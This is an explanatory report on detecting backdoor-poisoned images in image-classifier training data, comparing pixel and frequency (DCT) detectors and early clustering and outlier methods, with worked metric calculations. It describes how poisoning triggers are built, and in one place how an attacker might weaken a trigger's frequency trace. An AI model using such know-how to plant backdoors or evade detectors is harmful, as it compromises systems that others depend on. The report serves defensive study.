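# Detecting poisoned images from pixels and from frequencies: detection rates, false positives and the reasons for the gap

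## What does a detector of poisoned images have to decide, and how is it scored?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally the rest of the time. To attack an image classifier, the attacker usually adds images that carry the trigger to the training data, and the model learns to connect the trigger with the chosen answer. An image that carries a trigger is called poisoned, and one without a trigger is called clean.

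One defence is to look for the poisoned images themselves, using a detector that decides whether each image is poisoned. A pixel detector takes the raw pixel values as input. A frequency detector takes a transformed version of the image, usually a table of numbers that describes it as a sum of coarse and fine cosine patterns.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on clean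 speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer who checked only the average would find nothing odd. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 90.3% is an attack success rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) defines this as the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class once the attacker adds the trigger. The rate excludes images already in the target class because the model would probably assign them to that class anyway.

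The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger, and it varies widely between experiments. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, fewer than one in ten thousand, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, which contains the central comparison of pixels and frequencies, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the training data when they tested a trigger of their own design.

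### False labels and true ones

In the traffic-sign attack, each poisoned image has a false label, and anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such attacks "dirty-label", while *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses "corrupted-label". This report uses "changed-label".

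False labels make poisoned images easier to detect. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images whose labels are correct. This is hard because the model can learn the label "bird" from a picture that plainly shows a bird, without relying on a mark in the corner. When Tsipras and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled images and changed nothing else, only one target class passed 50% attack success, even with 25% poisoning. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, either by using a generative network to move it towards another class or by computing a small perturbation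 that confuses a classifier. The picture still looks like a bird to a person, but the model now learns the trigger more easily than the bird.

Whether a poisoned image's label is true or false does not directly affect pixel and frequency detectors, because they examine only the image. They need a visible or measurable trace in it, and whether there is one depends on the trigger.

### The triggers that recur

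Seven kinds of trigger come up again and again in the experiments:

- A small patch overwrites a few pixels with a fixed pattern, such as the yellow square on the stop sign or a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner.
- A watermark lays a logo or some text over a large part of the image, with the original still showing through.
- A blended picture is a whole second image mixed in faintly: Chen and colleagues computed each pixel as α × trigger + (1 − α) × original, with a Hello Kitty cartoon as one of their triggers.
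- A natural object is something that could plausibly belong in the scene, like the purple sunglasses that Chen and colleagues pasted onto faces.
- Faint noise, the method of Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, comes in two versions in later detection tests, one with a limit on the total size of the change (ℓ2) and one with a limit on the number of altered pixels (ℓ0).
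- Image warping adds no new content and instead shifts the existing pixels along a smooth, slightly wavy field, as Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed.
- A generated facial feature is a smile, a layer of makeup or a change of age that software paints onto a face; Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, produced theirs with the filters of a commercial photo app.

The later entries are harder for people to spot, which is largely why they were invented. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell altered images from originals, the testers got 28.0% of the images wrong with warping and between 2.6% and 7.7% wrong with four older triggers. Many early defences also assume that a trigger is small, fixed and in one place, which isn't true of warping or facial filters. A smile filter, for example, changes every face differently and leaves traces across the whole picture.

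A machine may be able to detect a trigger too faint for people to see, because the change can be large when measured numerically.

### Two moments at which a detector can act

A defender who trains the model can run the detector on the training set first and remove the images it flags. If the detector works, the backdoor never forms. A defender can also put the detector in front of a finished model and have it reject suspicious inputs. The backdoor remains in the model, but the attacker cannot trigger it.

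A defender cannot always choose between filtering the training set and screening the images a finished model receives. Guo and colleagues separate the case where the attacker contributes only some of the data from the case where the attacker trains the model and delivers it finished. In the latter case, the customer has no training set to filter and can only screen incoming images. That screening must also be fast. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot wait long for a verdict on a road sign. Zeng and colleagues intend their detector for both kinds of screening.

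A false alarm during training removes one clean image from the training set, while a false alarm in use makes the system refuse a legitimate input, perhaps a traveller's face at a passport gate.

### The image collections

Most of the figures come from four datasets. One of them, CIFAR-10, is a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Krizhevsky, one of its creators, describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as having 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

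GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains more than 50,000 photographs of road signs. The originals range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, according to its home page, *GTSRB dataset*, but researchers commonly rescale them. Nguyen and Tran, for instance, used 43 classes of sign at 32×32.

TSRD is a Chinese counterpart. Zeng and colleagues used 4,170 of its images only for testing, because they judged the dataset too small to train a good classifier. This makes it useful for measuring how well a detector works on images from an unfamiliar source. The originals vary in size. Baselight's *Chinese Traffic Signs*, a repost of images from the same database, has 58 categories and shows one sample of 127×114 pixels. The detectors that Zeng and colleagues tested accept only 32×32 inputs, so they must have shrunk the signs to fit.

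PubFig consists of photographs of public figures' faces, which the detector receives at 224×224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image contains 150,528 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Results on the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable, and Zeng and colleagues used a different type of detector for each.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold

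Most detectors compute a score for each image, which is higher when the image looks more suspicious. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores above it.

The detection rate is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags. Zeng and colleagues call it the backdoored data detection rate (BDR), but its more usual name is the true positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags, and therefore the share that a defender loses by deleting every flagged image. Guo and colleagues use its complement, the true negative rate, so a true negative rate of 98% means a false-positive rate of 2%. Accuracy is the share of all images, clean and poisoned, that the detector classifies correctly.

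A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate have to be read together, because either one is easy to make perfect on its own. Flagging every image gives a detection rate of 100%, and flagging none gives a false-positive rate of zero. Even random guessing can produce a high detection rate. On a hypothetical test set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images, a detector that flags nine out of ten at random would catch about 900 of the poisoned images, a detection rate of 90%, but would also flag about 900 of the clean ones.

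A detector that does examine the images can do better than this, but it still has to trade one rate against the other. Suppose that a real detector, run on the same 2,000 images, gives these counts as its operator lowers the threshold:

| Threshold | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 10 | 40% | 1% | 69.5% |
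| 0.5 | 900 | 150 | 90% | 15% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 990 | 600 | 99% | 60% | 69.5% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Every row shows the same detector at a different threshold. An advertisement could truthfully quote its 99% detection rate or its 1% false-positive rate, but no threshold gives both. Accuracy can also mislead, because it is 69.5% both at a threshold of 0.9, where the detector misses 600 poisoned images, and at 0.2, where it discards 600 clean ones.

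The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Random flagging gives a diagonal line, because the two rates rise together. A good detector's curve passes close to the top left corner, where every poisoned image is caught and no clean image is flagged. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It allows a fair comparison between detectors with different thresholds, but it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that nobody would use in practice.

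### Recovering a missing false-positive rate

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and detection rate for each trigger, but not the false-positive rate. Their test sets are half clean and half poisoned, so we can calculate it from the other two figures.

Write D for the detection rate, F for the false-positive rate and A for accuracy, all in per cent. On the poisoned half, the detector is right whenever it flags an image, so its score there is D. On the clean half it is right whenever it leaves an image alone, which gives 100 − F. Because the halves are the same size, overall accuracy is the plain average of the two:

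A = (D + 100 − F) / 2

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

F = 100 + D − 2A

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 gave a detection rate of 90% and an accuracy of 87.5%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 100 + 90 − (2 × 87.5) = 15%, which matches the table, where the detector flagged 150 of the 1,000 clean images.

When the published figures are rounded to two decimal places, the recovered false-positive rate, F, can be off by at most 0.015 percentage points. The formula can also be checked when a detector is tested on the same clean images with several different triggers at one fixed threshold. F depends only on the clean images, so the formula should return nearly the same value for each trigger.

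The half-and-half formula works only when the test set contains equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. If a fraction p of the images are poisoned, accuracy is A = pD + (1 − p)(100 − F), where D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, both in percent, so the larger group counts for more. If 1% of the images are poisoned, which is much closer to what a defender would meet in practice, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The half-and-half formula would then give it a false-positive rate of −98%, when the actual rate is 0.

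## What does a frequency transform show that pixels do not?

A frequency transform replaces an image's pixel values with numbers that each give the strength of one pattern covering the whole image. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the image, and high-frequency patterns switch between light and dark every pixel or two. Photographs consist mostly of gradual changes, so their high-frequency numbers are small. A trigger with sharp edges or fine noise makes those numbers larger.

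### The discrete cosine transform

Zeng and colleagues used the type-II discrete cosine transform (DCT), the most common version. It dates from 1974 (Strang, 1999, *The Discrete Cosine Transform*). They applied it to the whole image, rather than to blocks of 8×8 pixels as JPEG compression does, so a 32×32 image gives a 32×32 table of coefficients.

For an image of N₁ × N₂ pixels, write I(x, y) for the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, counting from 0. The coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

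C(u, v) = w(u) w(v) Σ I(x, y) cos[π(2x + 1)u / 2N₁] cos[π(2y + 1)v / 2N₂]

where the sum runs over all pixels. The weight w is √(1/N) at frequency 0 and √(2/N) at every other frequency, with N = N₁ for w(u) and N = N₂ for w(v). A colour image has three such tables, one per colour.

At u = v = 0 both cosines equal 1, so C(0, 0) depends only on the average brightness. At u = 1, v = 0 the pattern fades once from light on the left to dark on the right. Where u and v are largest, the pattern alternates at almost every pixel, like a chessboard. Researchers usually draw the table as a heatmap, with low frequencies at the top left and high ones at the bottom right.

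With these weights the transform is orthonormal, meaning the patterns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. It is therefore reversible, and the documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives the exact inverse. It also preserves distances, so the sum of squared differences between two images is the same in pixels and in coefficients. A trigger that is faint in the pixels is equally faint in the coefficients, because the transform changes only where the trigger's energy (the sum of its squared values) lies in the table.

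*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) gives different weights from the formula here, √(1/4N) and √(1/2N), as do Zeng and colleagues. SciPy uses those weights with a factor of 2 in front of the sum, which both papers omit. The formula as printed in the papers therefore makes every coefficient of an image a quarter of the size given here, but leaves the proportions between coefficients unchanged.

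### Eight pixels by hand

A single row of eight pixels can show the effect. For that row, coefficient k is w(k) Σ x(n) cos[π(2n + 1)k / 16], where w(0) = √(1/8) ≈ 0.354 and w(k) = 0.5 for every other k.

A ramp with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 adds up to 28, so its coefficient 0 is 28 × 0.354 = 9.90. For coefficient 1, the eight cosines are 0.981, 0.831, 0.556, 0.195, −0.195, −0.556, −0.831 and −0.981. Multiplying each cosine by the matching ramp value and adding the products gives −12.88. Coefficient 1 is half of that, −6.44.

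By comparison, if a row is black except for a brightness of 1 in the fourth position, each sum has only one nonzero term, so coefficient k is w(k) cos(7πk / 16).

| Coefficient | Ramp from 0 to 7 | Single bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | −6.44 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.46 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −0.49 |

The ramp has a total energy of 140, whether we sum the squares of its pixels or of its coefficients. Coefficient 0, the constant part, accounts for 98 of this, which leaves 42 for the variation along the row. The upper four coefficients, 4 to 7, contribute 0.043 of that 42, or 0.1%. The bright pixel has a total energy of 1, and the same four coefficients contribute 57% of it, or 66% if we leave out the constant part as we did for the ramp.

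If an attacker brightens the fourth pixel of the ramp from 3 to 7, no single value looks odd, because the ramp already ends in a 7. But the energy in the upper four coefficients rises from 0.043 to 8.8, about two hundredfold. The transform is linear, so the new coefficients are those of the ramp plus four times those of a lone pixel of value 1. A pixel detector could catch the same change from the 7 between a 2 and a 4, but it would first have to learn to compare neighbours.

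High-frequency coefficients are closely tied to differences between neighbouring pixels. Strang proves that each cosine pattern is an eigenvector of a matrix that takes second differences along the row. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels therefore equals the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by 2 − 2cos(πk/N). That multiplier is 0 for the constant pattern and almost 4 for the fastest-varying one. In the ramp, the seven steps of 1 give a sum of 7, and the weighted squared coefficients also add up to 7.

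### Fourier and wavelet transforms

The discrete Fourier transform, an alternative to the DCT, uses sines as well as cosines, so each coefficient is a complex number that records both the strength of a wave and its position. It treats the image as one tile in an endlessly repeating pattern, where the right edge of each tile touches the left edge of the next. The two edges rarely match, and the jump between them adds frequencies that do not come from the picture itself. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, identifies this mismatch as the main cause of a bright cross in the Fourier transforms of photographs. The DCT in effect joins the image to its own reflection, so the brightness does not jump at the border, although its slope can. MIT's course notes *Discrete Cosine Transform* derive the transform this way.

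A wavelet transform repeatedly splits an image into a coarser copy and the detail that the copy lacks. Each coefficient measures one range of frequencies in one region of the image. A small patch in a corner therefore changes only the few wavelet coefficients for that corner, whereas its energy spreads over the whole table of DCT coefficients.

### Why clean photographs have weak high frequencies

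Two neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing, such as a patch of sky or someone's cheek, so their values are similar. Randono measured this correlation in photographs from the STL10 collection, reduced to 96×96 grey pixels, and found that it is strongest between adjacent pixels and fades with distance at about the same rate in every direction.

The power spectrum, which gives the average squared strength at each frequency, shows the same regularity. In 1987 David Field observed that the power in photographs of natural scenes falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency divides the power by about four. According to *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008), this is expected if images have the same statistics at every magnification.

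The exponent typically ranges from 2 to 3, according to *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026), and is about 3 for Randono's STL10 photographs. In an image 32 pixels wide, the power at frequency 31 is about a thousandth of the power at frequency 1 if the exponent is 2, and about a thirty-thousandth if it is 3. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Falck, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) also reports that low frequencies in CIFAR-10 vary by orders of magnitude more than high ones.

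Researchers long disagreed about why the spectrum follows a power law. One explanation was that photographs contain edges, and a single edge has a 1/f² spectrum. Another was that the objects in photographs come in many sizes. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) derives the spectrum of artificial images made of overlapping discs of random size and brightness. If the disc sizes follow a power law, with many small discs and few large ones, the spectrum does too, whether the discs are opaque or partly transparent. Earlier simulations had shown that opaque discs with other size distributions can produce other spectra, so edges alone cannot explain the power law.

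The coefficients in the high-frequency part of the table are individually small, but there are so many that their total power can be significant. There are about four times as many coefficients between frequencies 16 and 32 as between 8 and 16. Under an exact 1/f² law, each has about a quarter as much power, so the two bands have the same total. With an exponent of 3, the upper band has half the total of the lower one. Because each high-frequency coefficient is small, a trigger can stand out there with much less energy than it would need at low frequencies.

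### What each trigger adds

Zeng and colleagues averaged the DCT tables of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 PubFig faces, first clean and then with each of several triggers. The clean averages fade steadily towards the high frequencies. Every trigger left strong high-frequency traces, and the same happened on both traffic-sign datasets. They tested generated facial features only on PubFig, because 32×32 images are too small for them, and faint noise only on the small images. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* (Rao, Wang and Liu, 2024) also reports that triggers disturb high-frequency components more than low ones. But an average over thousands of images can reveal a trace that is hard to find in any one of them, so these averages do not show how many poisoned images a detector would catch.

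The cause of the trace depends on the trigger, and Zeng and colleagues explain each one. The simplest case is a patch, which leaves a trace because a small, sharp-edged shape needs many frequencies to describe it, as the single bright pixel did. The same explanation applies to a pasted object and to the version of faint noise that alters only a few pixels.

The share of energy in the high frequencies depends on the patch's size. In the eight-pixel row, a bright bar three pixels wide has about 10% of its energy in the upper four coefficients, compared with 57% for the single pixel. The background also matters because the change to the image is the patch minus whatever it covers, so a white square on a white wall changes neither the pixels nor the frequencies.

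A watermark is added to the image's pixel values rather than pasted over them. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high frequencies it adds to the low correlation between the logo and the pixels around it. There may be a simpler explanation. The transform is linear, so unless some pixels exceed the maximum brightness, the coefficients of the watermarked image are exactly those of the original plus those of the watermark. The added high frequencies must then come from the watermark itself, whose letters and lines have sharp edges.

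Faint noise with a limit on its total size also leaves a trace, because it can be stronger than the photograph at high frequencies, though it is far weaker at low ones. If each pixel receives independent random noise with variance σ², every DCT coefficient also receives noise with variance σ², because the transform is orthonormal. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that CIFAR-10 images were strongest at low frequencies, while the noise was equally strong at all frequencies.

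Zeng and colleagues tested noise triggers that the attacker computes by optimisation, and they describe these triggers as high-frequency by nature. Yin and colleagues studied adversarial perturbations, the small computed changes that make a network misclassify an image. They found that these perturbations lean towards high frequencies against ordinarily trained networks, but shift towards low ones against networks trained to resist them. A faint computed pattern can therefore be mainly high-frequency or mainly low-frequency, depending on the model that the attacker optimises it against.

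### The doubtful case of blended pictures

The explanation for blended pictures is the weakest. Zeng and colleagues argue that mixing two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more, but arithmetically, mixing two ordinary photographs should reduce those differences.

Recall that each blended pixel is α × trigger + (1 − α) × original. The difference between two neighbouring pixels follows the same rule. If the two pictures are unrelated, the products of their differences cancel out on average, and the squared differences add up to

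α² × (trigger's squared differences) + (1 − α)² × (original's squared differences)

If both pictures are equally rough and α is 0.2, the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in the blend are 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 times those in the original. The same formula applies to the power at each frequency, so if both pictures have a 1/f² spectrum, the blend also has one, at 68% of the original power.

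The disc images of Zylberberg and colleagues support this. When a partly transparent disc lands on a pixel, the new brightness is a weighted mix of the disc's brightness and the pixel's previous brightness, as in a blended trigger. As long as the disc sizes followed a power law, transparency multiplied the whole spectrum by a constant and did not change its slope.

Yet the heatmaps do show strong high frequencies for the blended trigger. These may come from the trigger picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon, because cartoons have hard outlines and may contain much stronger high frequencies than a photograph. They may also come from the mixing method. Zeng and colleagues describe making random blends to train their detector by multiplying a second image by a small value and combining it with the first, but they do not mention dimming the first. Simple addition with a weight of 0.2 would raise the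 power by only 4% at every frequency if both pictures had the same spectrum. But it could also push some pixels past the maximum brightness, and cutting them off at white could create new edges. Zeng and colleagues argue for their explanation but do not test it against these alternatives. If the cartoon's outlines are responsible, an attacker could weaken the trace by choosing a picture with softer edges.

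### Generated faces

For generated facial features, Zeng and colleagues rely on Frank and colleagues' work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains an image generator against a classifier that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it step by step. One version of StyleGAN, a well-known GAN for faces, turns 100 numbers into an image of 1024×1024 pixels. Each enlargement, or upsampling, has to fill in missing pixels. The crudest method copies the nearest pixel, so that 3, 5 becomes 3, 3, 5, 5. This turns a smooth slope into a staircase with steps at regular intervals, and these steps require high frequencies.

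Frank and colleagues tested this cause by training three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms. One version copied pixels, one smoothed the copies lightly and one smoothed them over a wider area. The traces weakened as the smoothing increased. This evidence is much stronger than any for blended pictures, but it concerns whole generated images, and a trigger may alter only part of a picture, such as a smile.

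Many image generators now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. These generators tend to make the opposite error from GANs. In *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the output of several diffusion models with real photographs and found too little energy at middle and high frequencies, with a gap that widened as the frequency rose. They attribute the shortage to the last denoising steps, where fine detail forms. Predicting the noise is hardest in those steps, but the training objective gives them no extra weight.

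The shortage of high-frequency energy in diffusion images is avoidable. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a correction procedure that, after six rounds, brought the spectrum of generated images close to that of real ones. Further rounds could push it too high. Falck and colleagues changed how noise is added in training so that it corrupts all frequencies at the same rate. A simple classifier using two summary statistics of the high frequencies could tell standard diffusion images from real ones, but did poorly on images from the altered model. A facial trigger made with a diffusion model might therefore have too little high-frequency energy, or about the right amount, and a detector trained to look for an excess could miss it.

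## How did the first detectors that read raw pixels perform?

Researchers first tried to detect triggers from raw pixels in 2017, the year of the stop-sign attack. Their detectors could reject images of an obviously different kind, but did much worse on ordinary pictures poisoned with a small mark.

### Printed fours among handwritten digits

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) imagined a company that buys a trained network and has to screen the images fed to it. The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images. The seller had secretly trained it to give a chosen answer to any 4 printed in a computer font, which it did 99.2% of the time.

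The company has plenty of clean, labelled digits but no examples of the trigger, so it cannot train a classifier to tell clean images from poisoned ones. Liu and colleagues instead trained ten classifiers on 60,000 clean digits, each to tell one digit from the other nine. The detector accepts an image if any of the ten recognises it and flags it otherwise. One version used decision trees, which sort images by a series of yes-or-no rules, and another used support vector machines, which fit a boundary between two classes. Liu and colleagues mention no feature extraction, so the input was presumably the 784 pixel values.

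In a test on 10,000 clean digits and 1,016 printed fours, the decision trees detected 99.8% of the printed fours and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the clean digits. The support vector machines detected 72.6% and wrongly flagged 13.4%. Liu and colleagues report results at only one setting for each detector, so we don't know how many printed fours the trees would detect at a lower false-positive rate. The trees flagged about 1,220 clean digits because none of the ten trees recognised them, while the network they were protecting misread only about 2% of clean digits.

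This task was easier than finding a small patch, because the "trigger" was a whole image from a different source. A 3×3 patch changes only nine of the 784 pixels, so the classifier for sevens would probably accept a handwritten 7 with a patch in the corner.

The researchers who attacked a face-recognition model with around 50 poisoned photographs tried a simpler pixel test in the same year. They averaged all the training images, measured how far each image was from the average, and removed the farthest 5%. They tested this on two of their strongest attacks, one of which used faintly blended glasses. It removed only clean images and missed every poisoned one.

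### Activation clustering, 2018

Three later studies allow a better comparison because each applied the same kind of statistical method to both raw pixels and the internal features of a network trained on the suspect data. All three examine the images under one label at a time. In a changed-label attack, these include clean images and poisoned ones taken from other classes, and the method tries to separate the two groups without being told which images are poisoned.

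Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned images.
2. Run every training image through the network and record its activations, the outputs of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the images by label.
4. Compress each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
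5. Split each group in two with k-means. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, for example by retraining without it and checking whether the new model gives its images a different label.

The last step is needed because k-means always produces two clusters, even when every image is clean. For the raw-pixel version, the researchers skipped the network and applied the same compression and clustering to the pixel values.

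They tested the detector on MNIST, once with activations and once with raw pixels. The trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner, and each poisoned digit was labeled as the next digit up, with 9 labeled as 0. With 10% of each label poisoned, they report an accuracy of 99.97% for activations and 58.6% for raw pixels, which is below the 90% a detector would score by flagging nothing.

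They do not report detection rates or false-positive rates, but we can calculate both from the accuracy and the F1 score. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are poisoned, and equals 2T / (2T + errors), where T is the number of poisoned images caught. Out of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, an accuracy of 58.6% means 414 errors. With the raw-pixel F1 of 15.8%, T is about 39. The detector therefore misses about 61 poisoned images and wrongly flags about 353 of the 900 clean ones. Its detection rate and false-positive rate are both about 39%, so it does no better than flagging 39% of images at random.

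The same calculation for each label gives a more interesting picture:

| Label | Digit in the poisoned images | Detection rate, raw pixels | False-positive rate, raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 98% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 52% | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 83% | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 1% | 40% |
| 6 | 5 | 2% | 45% |
| 7 | 6 | 0% | 48% |
| 8 | 7 | 24% | 45% |
| 9 | 8 | 33% | 48% |

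The trigger was the same for every label, so the digits themselves must explain why the detection rate ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Under label 1, for instance, the detector flagged a third of the genuine 1s and almost none of the 0s.

The split among the ones may well have followed their slant. *DRtool* (2025) describes an automatic grouping of MNIST that produced two groups of ones, with one group more slanted than the other. Slant varies so much in handwriting that character-recognition systems commonly remove it first, according to *Morpho-MNIST* (2018).

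When Chen, Carvalho and colleagues poisoned 33% of each label, raw clustering improved to 90.8% accuracy and an F1 of 86.4%, which implies a detection rate of about 88% and a false-positive rate of about 8%. A third of the images under each label now showed a different digit, so a split between the two digits fitted the data much better, even though the trigger was no more visible than before.

The F1 scores printed for activations are too high for 10% poisoning. For label 0, the paper gives an F1 of 99.83%, but at 10% poisoning an accuracy of 99.89% would allow at most about 99.5%. The printed score fits 33% poisoning. This hardly affects the comparison, since the researchers report nearly identical activation results at 10%, 15% and 33%. They did not try clustering raw pixels on their other datasets because it had done so badly on simple digits.

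### Spectral signatures, 2018

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of clusters. "Spectral" refers to the spectrum of a matrix, not to image frequencies. Their method also begins by training a network on the suspect data. For each label, it takes the images' feature vectors from a late layer, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which they vary most (the first principal component). An image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. If the defender expects at most 500 poisoned images under a label, the method removes the 750 with the highest scores, and the defender retrains the network on the rest.

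The method works if the poisoned images determine the direction of greatest variation. Suppose a fraction ε of the images is poisoned, and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance Δ apart. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins the averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. To meet this condition, Δ has to be about 7.7 times σ at 10% poisoning and about 11 times σ at 5%.

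They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a label with 5,000 clean ones. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape. With 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven in the main experiments, a detection rate of at least 98.6%. With 250, it usually missed few or none, but in the worst case it missed 57, a detection rate of 77%. The backdoor in that case had formed poorly, with an attack success rate of only 74%.

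Tran and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but the number of images removed largely determines it. If the method catches all 500 poisoned images, the other 250 it removes are clean, or 5% of that label's clean images. The published algorithm treats every label the same way, so it would also remove 750 of the 5,000 images under each of the nine clean labels. The false-positive rate over the whole training set would then be 14%.

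The paper gives no detection rate for raw pixels. It plots one experiment, in which the scores of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images overlap heavily, and states that the signal in the input was too weak to detect. The scores overlapped even without the random flips and shifts normally applied during training, which would have moved the trigger around. The evidence against pixels is therefore weaker here than in the activation-clustering study, although it supports the same conclusion.

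### Heatmap clustering, 2022

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, used 32×32-pixel images of German traffic signs. They put a 3×3 yellow-green sticker on 50 km/h speed limit signs and labelled them as 80 km/h signs. They assumed the defender already knew which label was suspect.

Their method trains a network, then traces its prediction for each image back through the layers to produce a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed. It keeps the pixels that account for 99% of the total contribution and splits the heatmaps into two clusters with k-means. Its distance measure ignores shifts and rotations, so two images with the sticker in different places can still count as similar.

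The researchers ran the raw-pixel version only with 33% of the images with that label poisoned. They compressed the images with either principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, or independent component analysis.

| Input to k-means | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, principal components | 51.5% | 27.6% |
| Raw pixels, independent components | 32.0% | 21.5% |
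| Activations | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| Heatmaps | 99.9% | 0% |

Both raw-pixel versions had an accuracy below 67%, which is what a detector would get by flagging nothing. They also did much worse than raw clustering had done on MNIST at the same poisoning rate. This is probably because a 50 sign and an 80 sign look almost the same, so clustering can't easily separate the mislabeled signs from the clean ones. On MNIST, the poisoned images showed a completely different digit from the clean images with the same label.

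Detectors that use a network's features can also fail. When Schulth and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the images with one label, the attack still succeeded every time, but activation clustering and heatmap clustering both missed every poisoned image and flagged about 46% of the clean ones.

Detection can also fail when too many images are poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, reran both 2018 methods on network features. Both did well on small chest X-rays, but on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the whole training set poisoned, activation clustering detected no poisoned images and spectral signatures had an AUC of 0.545. All 5,000 poisoned images had the same label as the 5,000 clean ones. Tamang's version of activation clustering flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of a label's images, and both clusters were larger than that.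 Two groups of equal size are also equally far from their common average, so the spectral score cannot separate them.

### What varies most between images

Without labels marking which images are poisoned, clustering and outlier tests can only detect the largest differences between images. Both fail on raw pixels because those differences come from the picture's content, its lighting and the object's position.

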